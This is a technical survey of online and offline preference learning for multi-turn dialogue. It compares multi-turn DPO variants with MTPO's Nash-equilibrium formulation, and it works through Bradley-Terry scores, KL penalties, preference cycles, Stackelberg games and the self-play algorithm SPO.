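# Online preference learning for multi-turn dialogue: mirror descent and Nash equilibria compared with offline multi-turn DPO

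## Conversations, comparisons and offline multi-turn DPO

In preference learning, a rater, who may be a person or a second model, picks one of two outputs, and training makes a language model more likely to produce outputs like the chosen one. In dialogue, the two outputs can be entire conversations. Offline methods train the model on stored conversations and the raters' choices between them. Online methods have the model hold new conversations during training and train it on comparisons between those.

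The standard offline method is direct preference optimization (DPO). *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced it for single replies, and other researchers have since extended it to conversations of several turns. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani, Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) proposed an online method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO), which compares a model's new conversations with one another. Both approaches represent a conversation mathematically in the same way and penalize the model for drifting from its starting point.

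### A conversation as a decision process

This setup is a Markov decision process, a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action taken. A conversation has $H$ turns. At turn $h$, the state $x_h$ is the transcript so far, ending with the user's latest message, and the action $y_h$ is the model's whole reply. The user then answers, and the transcript with both messages added becomes the next state $x_{h+1}$. Conversations meet the requirement that only the current state matters because the state contains everything both sides have written.

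The model's policy $\pi$ assigns a probability $\pi(y_h \mid x_h)$ to each possible reply $y_h$, given the transcript $x_h$. The transition $p(x_{h+1} \mid x_h, y_h)$ describes how the user responds, which is random and outside the model's control. Suppose a user writes "What time is my train to Leeds?" and the model asks which station the user leaves from. Perhaps eight users in ten name a station and two give up. The policy determines how often the model asks this question, but the user determines whether it gets an answer. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024) stress in *Regressing the Relative Future* that this randomness is what separates dialogue from the single-reply setting of most earlier preference methods.

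One complete conversation, with the replies of both sides, is a trajectory $\tau$. Its probability is a product over turns:

$$\Pr_\pi(\tau) = \big[\pi(y_1 \mid x_1)\, p(x_2 \mid x_1, y_1)\big] \times \cdots \times \big[\pi(y_H \mid x_H)\, p(x_{H+1} \mid x_H, y_H)\big].$$

We can calculate the policy's factors exactly because the policy is a language model. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the probability of a reply is the product of its token probabilities. For example, a reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. We have no such formula for the user's factors.

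### Comparisons and scores

A rater compares two complete conversations that start from the same opening and picks one. A preference model $P(x_{H+1} \succ x'_{H+1})$ gives the probability that the rater picks the conversation ending in $x_{H+1}$ over the one ending in $x'_{H+1}$. A value of 0.7 means that about 70 raters in 100 would pick the first, and the reverse preference has probability 0.3. The training algorithm usually receives a single choice sampled with this probability, and it gets no feedback on individual turns.

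Most methods add an assumption about where these probabilities come from. Under the Bradley-Terry model each conversation has a score $r$, and the preference probability depends on the gap between two scores:

$$P(x_{H+1} \succ x'_{H+1}) = \sigma\big(r(x_{H+1}) - r(x'_{H+1})\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Scores of 2 and 1 give $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and so do scores of 102 and 101. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, trace the formula to a model of noisy judgment in which the rater adds a random error to each score and picks the higher total. If the errors follow the standard Gumbel distribution, the probability of each choice is exactly the sigmoid $\sigma$ of the score difference.

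The assumption reduces a large table of pairwise probabilities to one score per conversation. It also places the conversations in a single order. If conversation A scores one point above B, and B one point above C, then raters must prefer A to C with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$, so the scores cannot fit data in which raters often prefer C to A. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual procedure before DPO, fits a network called a reward model to these scores, then trains the policy to produce outputs that score highly.

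### The reference policy and the KL penalty

Training starts from a reference policy $\mu$, usually a model already fine-tuned on example replies. The objective subtracts a penalty for moving away from $\mu$. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty is needed because a learned reward is accurate only for outputs similar to those it was trained on, and because without it the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring replies.

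The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. At a state $x$ it is

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot \mid x)\big) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)}.$$

If there are only two possible replies, and $\mu$ gives them probabilities 0.5 and 0.5 while $\pi$ gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is $0.9 \ln 1.8 + 0.1 \ln 0.2 \approx 0.37$. It is zero when both policies give the same probabilities.

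For a whole conversation, the relevant distance is between the distributions over trajectories that $\pi$ and $\mu$ produce with the same users. Every transition probability appears in both the numerator and the denominator of $\Pr_\pi(\tau)/\Pr_\mu(\tau)$, so the users' unknown probabilities cancel. The logarithm of this ratio is then a sum of one log-ratio per turn, and Shani and colleagues prove that the divergence over trajectories equals the expected sum of the divergences at the states that $\pi$ visits. Three turns with a divergence of 0.37 each give a total of about 1.1. This total is multiplied by a coefficient $\alpha$ and subtracted from the score, so with $\alpha = 0.1$ the penalty is 0.11 points.

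### Direct preference optimization for one reply

DPO begins with the case $H = 1$, a prompt $x$ and one reply $y$. The penalized objective is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\mu(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

Its solution reweights the reference policy by the exponential of the score:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \mu(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\alpha}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y'} \mu(y' \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y')/\alpha}.$$

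We can check this by solving the formula for $r$ and substituting the result into the objective, which becomes $\alpha \log Z(x) - \alpha\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x))$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the divergence reaches its minimum of zero exactly when $\pi = \pi^*$. If there are two replies, equally likely under $\mu$, with scores of 1 and 0, the optimal policy gives the better reply probability 0.73 at $\alpha = 1$ and 0.88 at $\alpha = 0.5$.

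The normalizing constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply, far too many to enumerate. DPO avoids the calculation by writing the score in terms of the policy,

$$r(x,y) = \alpha \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} + \alpha \log Z(x),$$

and noticing that Bradley-Terry needs only a difference of scores. The chosen reply $y^w$ and the rejected reply $y^l$ answer the same prompt, so $\alpha \log Z(x)$ occurs in both scores and drops out. Replacing the unknown $\pi^*$ with the policy in training gives a loss for each stored pair:

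$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y^w \mid x)}{\mu(y^w \mid x)} - \alpha \log \frac{\pi(y^l \mid x)}{\mu(y^l \mid x)} \right).$$

Training starts with $\pi = \mu$, so both log-ratios are zero and the predicted preference is 0.5. Each gradient step raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the policy still ranks in the wrong order get more weight. The procedure is appealing largely because it needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training.

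### From one reply to a whole conversation

The simplest way to apply DPO to dialogue is to keep the loss unchanged, treat all earlier turns as one long prompt, and train only the last reply, a common practice that Gao and colleagues describe. According to *MUSIC* (2025), a paper on reward models for dialogue, widely used preference datasets consist mostly of single-turn pairs or of conversations that differ only in the final turn. *Olmo 3* (2025) also limits the differences in its multi-turn pairs to the final turn, to avoid ambiguity when turns of the same conversation differ in quality. Such pairs provide no direct signal about the earlier replies.

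Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, instead apply Bradley-Terry to complete trajectories. Their multi-turn DPO loss adds up the log-ratios of all the model's replies in the chosen trajectory and subtracts the same sum for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{multi}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \alpha \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi(y_h^w \mid x_h^w)}{\mu(y_h^w \mid x_h^w)} - \alpha \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \frac{\pi(y_h^l \mid x_h^l)}{\mu(y_h^l \mid x_h^l)} \right).$$

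The user's tokens stay in the transcript as context for the model, but the training code masks them out of the sums. Without the mask, the loss would train the model to predict the user's messages as if they were its own output.

If $\alpha = 1$ and conversations have two turns, the current policy might make the chosen replies 1.5 and 1.2 times as likely as $\mu$ does, and the rejected replies 0.8 and 1.0 times as likely. The products are then 1.8 and 0.8, the difference of log-ratios is $\ln 2.25 \approx 0.81$, and the predicted probability of the rater's choice is 0.69. The loss depends only on each conversation's total log-ratio, so a weak reply in the chosen conversation gets the same upward weight as the reply that made the rater prefer that conversation. This error averages out only over many pairs.

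Xiong and colleagues worked on mathematics problems in which a code interpreter replaces the user and always returns the same output for the same program. They collected new trajectories between rounds of training, and the accuracy of one fine-tuned model, Gemma-1.1-it-7B, rose from 77.5% to 83.9% on the school-level problems of GSM8K and from 46.1% to 51.2% on the harder MATH set. Their derivation covers only such predictable environments. When a human replies instead, the loss is biased because chance variation in the replies affects the comparison between trajectories.

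Another multi-turn loss weights the turns unequally. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, start from the observation that every state has its own normalizing constant. Two conversations reach different states once their replies diverge, so the constants no longer match. Shi and colleagues place the KL penalty on how often the policy visits each pair of state and reply, which leaves a single constant, and they normalize for length so that it cancels between conversations of unequal length. In the resulting loss, called DMPO, the log-ratio at turn $h$ has the weight

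$$\frac{\gamma^{h-1}\,(1-\gamma^{H-h+1})}{1-\gamma^{H}},$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. For three turns and $\gamma = 0.9$ the weights are 1, 0.63 and 0.30. They sum to 1.93, against 1.47 for a conversation of two turns, so the longer conversation carries more total weight. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) corrects for this in dialogues where an assistant must collect details before using a tool. There the rejected conversation skips some of the necessary questions and is always the shorter one, and the corrected loss divides each weight by the sum of the weights.

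In their offline form, all these losses fit the policy to a fixed dataset. *OffSeeker* (2026) trained its research agent this way to avoid the cost of online interaction. A fine-tuned model produced several trajectories for each task, and a language model scored them. *OffSeeker* then paired the two best with the two worst, discarded ties, and trained on about 21,000 pairs. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026) applies DMPO to higher- and lower-scoring attempts at command-line tasks. However, the stored transcripts stay the same as training changes the policy. In use, the policy must continue from its own earlier replies, which may look unlike anything in the dataset. Gao and colleagues call this mismatch covariate shift.

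### Judging a turn or judging a conversation

Raters could also compare two candidate replies at every turn, which would produce more feedback per conversation. Shani and colleagues object that the value of a reply often depends on what comes later. In their example, answering a user directly is normally right, but asking a question may be better when the request lacks necessary details. A rater who sees only the two replies cannot tell, because the question's value depends on how the user responds and how the model uses that response. Their other example is a seller whose high opening price looks like a mistake on its own but may be sensible as part of a bargaining strategy.

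Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024), in *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, studied when a model should ask for clarification. They suspected that raters who see only the next turn favour complete but presumptuous answers. In their method, the model asks its question, a simulated user with one meaning in mind replies, and the model gives a final answer. The label depends on whether that answer matches what the user meant, and a tie goes to the direct answer so that the model does not learn to ask needlessly. On a test set of 1,960 factual questions, more than half of them ambiguous, these labels improved F1, which combines correctness and completeness, by 4 to 5% over standard labels for three base models. Because simulated users supplied the labels, the experiment supports judging after the user has answered but does not confirm the suspicion about human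 raters.

Judging conversations at the end also has a drawback, because one choice covers every reply in both conversations. If a rater prefers the conversation with the clarifying question, the preference does not show whether the question or the later answer made the difference.

### Two departures from the offline recipe

Online methods collect conversations from the current policy during training. In each round, MTPO runs the current policy through two new conversations from each opening in a batch, and a preference model compares the two results. The training transcripts therefore change with the policy and include situations created by its own earlier replies.

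MTPO also changes the goal of training, which fresh sampling alone does not do. Xiong and colleagues, for example, sampled new data between rounds but kept the Bradley-Terry score. RLHF keeps its reward fixed once it is fitted, whereas MTPO trains the policy to maximize the probability that raters prefer its conversations to those of an opponent. The opponent is the current policy itself, so it becomes harder to beat as the policy improves. This makes training a game between two policies, whose solution is a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time.

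## The preference game and its equilibrium

In the preference game, each of two players picks a policy. Both policies then hold a conversation from the same opening, each with its own user, and a rater compares the results. The first player's payoff is the probability that the rater prefers its conversation, averaged over everything random in the two conversations:

$$P(\pi \succ \pi') = \mathbb{E}_{x_{H+1}\sim \pi,\; x'_{H+1}\sim \pi'}\big[P(x_{H+1} \succ x'_{H+1})\big].$$

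The second player receives $1 - P(\pi \succ \pi')$. The game is symmetric, so a policy playing against a copy of itself wins half the time.

This symmetry fixes the value of the game. Whatever policy the first player picks, the second can pick the same one and hold the payoff to 1/2, so the first player cannot guarantee more than that. The second player faces the same limit. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 adds that, when players may randomize, the most the first player can guarantee equals the least to which the second can hold it. Both amounts must then be 1/2, and some policy $\pi^*$ satisfies

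$$P(\pi^* \succ \pi') \ge \tfrac12 \quad \text{for every policy } \pi'.$$

If both players use $\pi^*$, neither gains by switching, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium. The exploitability of a policy $\pi$ is the amount by which its best opponent's win probability exceeds one half, $\max_{\pi'} P(\pi' \succ \pi) - \tfrac12$. A policy that loses 60% of the time to its best opponent has exploitability 0.1, and the equilibrium policy has exploitability 0.

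The theorem requires that players can mix policies, for example by tossing a coin before the conversation and then following $\pi_1$ or $\pi_2$ throughout. Shani and colleagues construct a single policy that produces the same distribution of conversations without the coin. At each state, it weights $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ by how likely each was to reach that state. Suppose $\pi_1$ always opens with a clarifying question and $\pi_2$ does so 20% of the time. If the coin is fair, a conversation that opens with a question came from $\pi_1$ with probability $0.5/(0.5+0.1) = 5/6$, so the combined policy gives $\pi_1$ that weight when it continues the conversation.

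### Origins in voting theory

The equilibrium comes from social choice theory, which studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that voters with consistent individual rankings can produce a majority cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No candidate in this cycle is a Condorcet winner, a candidate who beats every rival. Copeland's rule picks the candidate who beats the most rivals, but it often ends in a tie.

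Germain Kreweras in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984 studied the maximal lottery, a probability distribution over candidates that no other distribution beats more than half the time. It is the equilibrium of the preference game, and machine learning researchers also call it the von Neumann winner or the minimax winner.

*Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) cites a proof that no other solution satisfies both population consistency and composition consistency. Population consistency means that if two groups of voters each accept a lottery, the merged group accepts it too, which is useful for anyone who combines preference datasets. Composition consistency means that adding near-duplicates of one candidate leaves the other candidates' chances unchanged, which matters because language models produce many near-duplicates.

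Wang and colleagues also showed how to find the equilibrium in sequential problems when preferences depend only on the final state. Two copies of a reinforcement learning algorithm designed for changing rewards play each other. After each episode, one copy receives the rater's verdict as its reward and the other receives the opposite. Dialogue always meets the condition on preferences because its final state is the full transcript.

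Munos, Valko and colleagues (2024), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, applied the idea to language models that give single replies, using the algorithm Nash-MD. Swamy, Dann and colleagues (2024), in *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, applied it to whole trajectories in simulated control tasks. They proved that, because the game is symmetric, a single policy training against itself also approaches the equilibrium without a second learner, and they built the algorithm SPO on this result. Shani and colleagues then defined the game for conversations with a user.

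### Three strategies in a cycle

Suppose an assistant receives an ambiguous request and has three strategies. It can ask what the user means and then answer (A), guess the meaning and answer at once (B), or give a long answer that covers every meaning (C). Raters prefer A to B 90% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time.

| Strategy | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average | Equilibrium share |
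|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 90% | 40% | 60% | 4/9 |
| B | 10% | 50% | 90% | 50% | 1/9 |
| C | 60% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 4/9 |

To find the equilibrium, suppose a policy plays A, B and C with probabilities $a$, $b$ and $c$. Its win rate exceeds one half by $0.1c - 0.4b$ against an opponent that always plays A, by $0.4a - 0.4c$ against B, and by $0.4b - 0.1a$ against C. All three are zero when $a = c = 4b$, so the probabilities are 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9. This policy wins exactly half the time against each strategy, and therefore against any mixture of them.

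A Bradley-Terry model gives a different answer. Munos and colleagues prove that its best-fitting scores reproduce each option's average win rate against the data used to fit them. If the three strategies are equally common in that data, the averages are 60% for A, 50% for B and 40% for C, so A gets the highest score. The fitted scores are about 0.42 for A, 0 for B and −0.42 for C, which imply that A beats C in 70% of comparisons. A policy that maximizes this score always plays A, even though A actually beats C in only 40% of comparisons.

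The ranking also depends on which conversations the raters saw. If 48% of the data came from A, 4% from B and 48% from C, their average win rates would be 47%, 50% and 53%, and C would rank first. If the data came from the equilibrium policy, all three averages would be 50% and the fitted scores would be equal. A preference model takes both conversations as input, so with enough data and a flexible enough network it can learn the three true percentages from any of these mixtures.

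### The game with a penalty

Training also has to keep the policy near the reference policy $\mu$. Shani and colleagues therefore change the payoff to

$$P_\alpha(\pi \succ \pi') = P(\pi \succ \pi') - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_p(\pi\,\|\,\mu) + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_p(\pi'\,\|\,\mu),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}_p$ is the divergence between the distributions over complete conversations. Each player pays for its own distance from $\mu$ and gains from the opponent's. The two payoffs still sum to 1, so the value of the game is still 1/2.

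Because the user's transition probabilities cancel, this divergence is the expected sum of the per-turn divergences, $\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\sum_h \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x_h]\big]$. The training code can therefore estimate the penalty from sampled conversations without a model of the user. User replies still affect the penalty because they help determine which states the policy visits.

An equilibrium exists by Maurice Sion's 1958 extension of the minimax theorem. The theorem applies because, when a player mixes two policies as described above, the mixture's win rate is the average of their win rates and its penalty is at most the average of their penalties.

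The equilibrium is also unique. Suppose there were two, $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, and consider the first turn at which they differ in some reachable state. They behave identically before that turn, so both reach the state with the same probability. Because KL divergence is strictly convex, the half-and-half mixture has a strictly smaller penalty there than the average of the two penalties. Against any opponent, the mixture therefore does strictly better than the average of $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, which is at least 1/2. The mixture would then score more than 1/2 against itself, which is impossible. Munos and colleagues prove uniqueness for single replies with a related convexity argument. Shani and colleagues prove it for conversations by showing that MTPO's sequence of policies converges to any equilibrium, so there can be only one.

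For a single choice, the equilibrium has the same form as the DPO solution, with the win rate against the equilibrium in place of the score:

$$\pi^*_\alpha(y) \propto \mu(y)\, e^{P(y \succ \pi^*_\alpha)/\alpha}.$$

The policy appears on both sides of the equation, so solving for it generally requires iteration. If $\mu$ plays the three strategies equally often and $\alpha = 0.1$, the shares are about 51.7%, 16.5% and 31.8%. As $\alpha$ grows, the shares approach one third each, and as it shrinks, they approach 4/9, 1/9 and 4/9.

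### What the penalty costs

The equilibrium of the penalized game can lose to an opponent that pays no penalty. In the example, always playing A beats it 53.4% of the time. How much it can lose follows from its definition. The policy scores at least 1/2 in the penalized game, and moving the penalties to the other side gives

$$P(\pi^*_\alpha \succ \pi') \ge \tfrac12 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_p(\pi^*_\alpha\,\|\,\mu) - \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}_p(\pi'\,\|\,\mu).$$

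The last term is zero against $\mu$ itself, so the equilibrium always does at least as well as the model from which training started. The guarantee weakens quickly for opponents far from $\mu$. An opponent that at each turn always gives one particular reply, to which $\mu$ assigns probability 0.01, has a divergence of $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ per turn, or 13.8 over three turns. The guaranteed win rate is then about 36% with $\alpha = 0.01$, while with $\alpha = 0.1$ the bound is negative and guarantees nothing. Specific long replies have probabilities much smaller than 0.01, which makes the bound weaker still.

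Munos and colleagues accept this limitation because a preference model, like a learned reward, may be unreliable far from the reference policy. A large predicted win for a distant opponent may be an error in the model. This is a good reason to penalize distance, but the penalty makes "preferred over any other policy" an overstatement for the policies these algorithms aim to find.

### Evidence for cycles

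Wang and colleagues and Swamy and colleagues both cite psychological research, chiefly Amos Tversky's 1969 experiments, as evidence that preferences can be intransitive. Swamy and colleagues also cite a 1954 paper by Kenneth May on combining the preferences of many people. Munos and colleagues more cautiously describe intransitivity in individuals as a longstanding subject of research. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) cites later reports of cycles in human feedback and in language models' judgments. This literature makes cycles plausible but doesn't establish how often they occur when whole conversations are compared, which determines how much the game improves on a score.

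Pooling raters' preferences can create a cycle even if every rater is consistent. In an example by Munos and colleagues, one rater ranks three replies 3, 1, 2 from best to worst, another ranks them 2, 3, 1, and another 1, 2, 3. Two of the three raters then prefer reply 1 to reply 2, two prefer 2 to 3, and two prefer 3 to 1. Pásztor and colleagues work through the same pattern with groups of raters of any size, and the cycle disappears once one group contains more than half the raters.

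If each rater ranks the strategies consistently, these cycles can only be so strong. A consistent ranking agrees with at most two of the three links in a cycle, so the three percentages can sum to at most 200%. The percentages for strategies A, B and C sum to 240%, which could arise only if individual raters were inconsistent too, perhaps because they notice accuracy in one comparison and length in another.

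In dialogue, preferences between policies can also form a cycle when everyone agrees on which conversations are better. Munos and colleagues illustrate this with an example adapted from a classic dice puzzle. Suppose one policy leads to conversations of quality 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second leads to 1, 6 or 8, and a third to 3, 5 or 7, and everyone prefers the higher number. The first policy beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in 5 of 9 cases. If unpredictable users cause the spread, the assistant cannot choose the conversation of quality 9. Wang and colleagues therefore equate the von Neumann winner with the policy that has the highest expected score only when raters follow a score and transitions are deterministic.

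To test how preference cycles affect training, Swamy and colleagues built intransitive preferences for a simulated control task by combining groups with different aims. Training with a reward model always ended in a deterministic policy, while their method consistently found the minimax winner. Because the preferences were artificial, the experiment supports the method for cases where cycles occur but doesn't measure how common cycles are.

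### Margins and minorities

The equilibrium policy is guaranteed to win at least half of its comparisons against the strongest opponent, but how well it does against weaker ones doesn't affect its selection. Suppose A beats B and C 51% of the time each, while B beats C 99% of the time. There is no cycle, and the equilibrium policy always chooses A. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to balanced data ranks B first, because B's average win rate is 66% and A's is 51%, counting 50% for each against itself. Many people would also choose B, which almost ties with A and does far better against C.

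Supporters of the game can answer that B ranks first only because the data include C. Without C, the same raters would put A ahead of B, and a poor option that nobody intends to use should not reverse that order. Removing C does not change the equilibrium.

Ignoring margins also affects how a policy treats risk. Suppose a risky reply leads 40% of users to a conversation with score 10 and 60% to one with score −3, while a safe reply always leads to a score of 0. The risky reply has the higher average score, 2.2, but under the Bradley-Terry formula it wins only 43% of comparisons with the safe one. Reward maximization therefore favors the risky reply, while the game favors the safe one. Neither choice is clearly right, because Bradley-Terry scores measure how reliably raters agree on a comparison. A flaw that every rater notices produces a large gap in scores, even if none of them cares much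 about it.

The equilibrium gives minorities no special protection. If 51% of raters prefer one conversation and 49% the other, the equilibrium without a penalty always produces the first, and the 49% never get what they prefer. Swamy and colleagues describe randomization as a way to avoid leaving a large part of the population consistently unhappy, but the equilibrium does not randomize when there is a plain majority. With an exact tie, every policy is an equilibrium, including one that always picks the same conversation.

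The penalty preserves some variety. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a reference policy that produces both conversations equally often, the 51% majority gets its preferred conversation 52.5% of the time. This variety comes from the penalty rather than the game, since a Bradley-Terry objective with a KL penalty also shifts gradually as opinion changes.

The argument about diversity is stronger when preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of nearly equal size, each with a firm preference between a different pair of replies and none between the others. The equilibrium gives each reply close to a third of the probability, and small changes in group sizes move these shares only slightly. Maximizing a reward without a penalty selects a single reply, and a tiny change in group sizes can change which one.

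### Objections to random policies

Pásztor and colleagues object that a random policy may be undesirable where users need consistent and reliable behaviour. For the same request, one person may get a clarifying question and another a long answer.

In a cycle, however, an opponent can exploit any fixed choice. Always playing A loses 60% of comparisons to C, and always playing B or C loses 90% to its best opponent. The optimal policy for RLHF or DPO is also random. Like the penalized equilibrium, it gives some probability to every reply that $\mu$ might give. If an operator had the model always use its most likely strategy, which is A in the example, exploitability would rise from 0.034 to 0.1.

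### Games with a leader or with more players

Pásztor and colleagues propose a Stackelberg game, in which the players move in turn. The Leader gives a reply $y$, and the Follower sees it before giving its own reply $y'$. With $\omega$ for the Follower's policy, $\omega_0$ for its reference policy and a separate penalty for each player, the objective for a prompt $x$ is

$$\max_\pi \min_\omega \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim \omega(\cdot \mid x,y)} P(y \succ y') + \alpha_F\, \mathrm{KL}(\omega\,\|\,\omega_0)[x,y]\Big] - \alpha_L\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\mu)[x].$$

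Randomizing no longer helps the Leader, because the Follower responds to the actual reply. Without penalties, there is always a solution in which neither player randomizes. In the three-strategy example, the Leader plays A and the Follower answers with C. A wins 40% of the time against this best response, while B and C would each win only 10% against theirs. The Leader becomes predictable but loses the guaranteed 50% win rate.

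The Follower can also improve answers after training. In a balanced cycle with three types of user, repeated sampling from the Nash equilibrium shows a given user their favourite reply with probability 56% within two attempts and 70% within three. The Leader and Follower together reach 67% and 100%, because the Follower always moves to a different reply. Much of this gain comes from remembering the last attempt, since a Nash policy that never repeated itself would reach the same two figures.

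Pásztor and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on prompts from HelpSteer2, a dataset of single-turn dialogues with human ratings. According to a preference model estimated from the same dataset, the Leader tied with a Nash-MD policy at 50.3%, and the Follower beat that policy 59.4% of the time. The Follower had the advantage of an existing answer to improve, but its training also mattered, because the Nash-MD policy won only 47.6% of comparisons when asked to improve the Leader's answers.

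Results were mixed for a larger model with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of general chat quality, the Follower had a length-corrected win rate of 44.6%, compared with 35.0% for the Leader. But the Follower was less accurate at following checkable instructions, at 61.9% compared with 71.7%. The method would be harder to use for whole conversations, because the Follower would have to see one finished conversation and then hold another with the same user.

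The game can also have more than two players. If each policy's payoff is its average win rate against all the others, the symmetric equilibrium stays the same, because a player who deviates still faces only copies of $\pi^*$, as in the two-player game. The solution changes if the opponents are a fixed collection of different policies, because the best response to that collection may lose to a policy outside it.

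The solution changes if each policy is scored by its chance of being ranked first, even when all players are free to adapt. Suppose 45% of raters rank three conversations A, X, B, another 45% rank them B, X, A, and the remaining 10% put X first. Then 55% of raters prefer X to A and 55% prefer X to B, so both players in the two-player equilibrium always produce X, a compromise that most raters accept. If three players all produced X, each would come first a third of the time, but a player who switched to A would come first with 45% of raters. Scoring by first place therefore rewards conversations that a large minority likes best.

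## From a verdict on whole conversations to a value for each turn

Training changes the probabilities of individual replies, but the preference game produces a payoff only once, after both conversations have ended. Reinforcement learning usually handles a late payoff by estimating the average payoff of conversations in which the model gives a certain reply at a certain point, then making replies with above-average estimates more likely. This is harder in self-play because the payoff changes as the opponent changes.

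### Turning comparisons into rewards

If raters' preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, new trajectories can all be compared with the same stored one. Wang and colleagues repeat each comparison many times and invert the sigmoid to turn the win rate into a score difference, which an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can use as its reward. The procedure keeps a set of score functions that fit the earlier answers and consults raters only when those functions give different results for a new trajectory. The number of questions therefore depends on how complex the score function is and doesn't grow with the number of trajectories the learner needs.

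A fixed opponent fails when preferences form a cycle. In the earlier example with strategies A, B and C, C has the highest win rate if the stored conversation came from A, A has the highest if it came from B, and B has the highest if it came from C. The reward would therefore depend on an arbitrary choice of opponent made before training.

For general preferences, Wang and colleagues use a Markov game, which extends a Markov decision process to several players. Each of two players controls an independent copy of the original process. Only the reward connects the copies, and it is the probability that the rater prefers the first player's trajectory. Each player may use only policies that look at its own copy, so in dialogue neither model can react to what the other writes. An equilibrium under this restriction is also an equilibrium of the preference game.

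In dialogue, where preferences depend only on the final state, the Markov game reduces to the scheme mentioned earlier, with two learners that receive opposite rewards. Once the opponent's conversation has ended, the first player's reward depends only on its own final state, so it faces an ordinary decision process whose reward changes between episodes. Researchers call this an adversarial Markov decision process because the theory allows an adversary to choose the rewards. A learner's regret is the difference between the total reward the best fixed policy would have earned over the same episodes and what the learner earned. If both players have low regret, their average policies are close to equilibrium, because a policy that reliably beat one player's average policy would have earned the other player more reward than it actually received.

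Each learner receives its reward at the last step and zero at every earlier step. For problems small enough to list every state, Wang and colleagues combine this scheme with an existing algorithm and obtain a bound on the number of episodes proportional to

$$\frac{|\mathcal{X}|^2\,|\mathcal{Y}|\,H^3}{\epsilon^2},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Here $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of states, $|\mathcal{Y}|$ is the number of replies, and $\epsilon$ is twice the exploitability that remains. A conversation has far too many states for this bound to be useful. With only ten possible replies and ten possible user answers per turn, three turns produce about a million transcripts, and the expression is around $10^{16}$ for $\epsilon = 0.1$.

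When the state doesn't record everything raters care about, Wang and colleagues return to the Markov game and adapt optimistic maximum likelihood estimation. This method keeps all the transition and preference models that explain the collected data nearly as well as the best one, and plans with the most favorable. For dialogue, this would require a set of candidate models of the user. Wang and colleagues left open whether a standard algorithm with a single learner could find the equilibrium instead.

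### SPO and the share of wins

Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), the algorithm of Swamy and colleagues, uses only one learner. Two identical learners that start from the same policy and receive the same feedback stay identical, so the second is redundant. The reward still changes during training, however, because it depends on the current policy. At round $t$, a trajectory $\tau$ earns its expected win rate against trajectories from $\pi_t$:

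$$r_t(\tau) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau' \sim \pi_t}\big[P(\tau \succ \tau')\big].$$

The theoretical version of SPO repeats three steps. It first computes this reward for every trajectory. Then, for each history and each possible action, it averages the reward over the ways $\pi_t$ might continue. Finally, it multiplies the action's probability by an exponential of that average minus the average for the history, and rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

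After $T$ rounds, this procedure guarantees a limit on the exploitability of the average policy, an equal mixture of all $T$ policies. On the scale from 0 to 1 used for win rates here, the bound is

$$2H\sqrt{\frac{\ln |\mathcal{Y}|}{T}}.$$

For three turns and ten possible replies, reducing the bound to 0.05 takes about 33,000 rounds. That number depends on the number of replies only through a logarithm, but the proof assumes that exact values are computed at every possible history in each round. Swamy and colleagues also prove a faster rate when one policy beats all the others by a clear margin. The error then shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/T$, although the bound grows with the number of policies.

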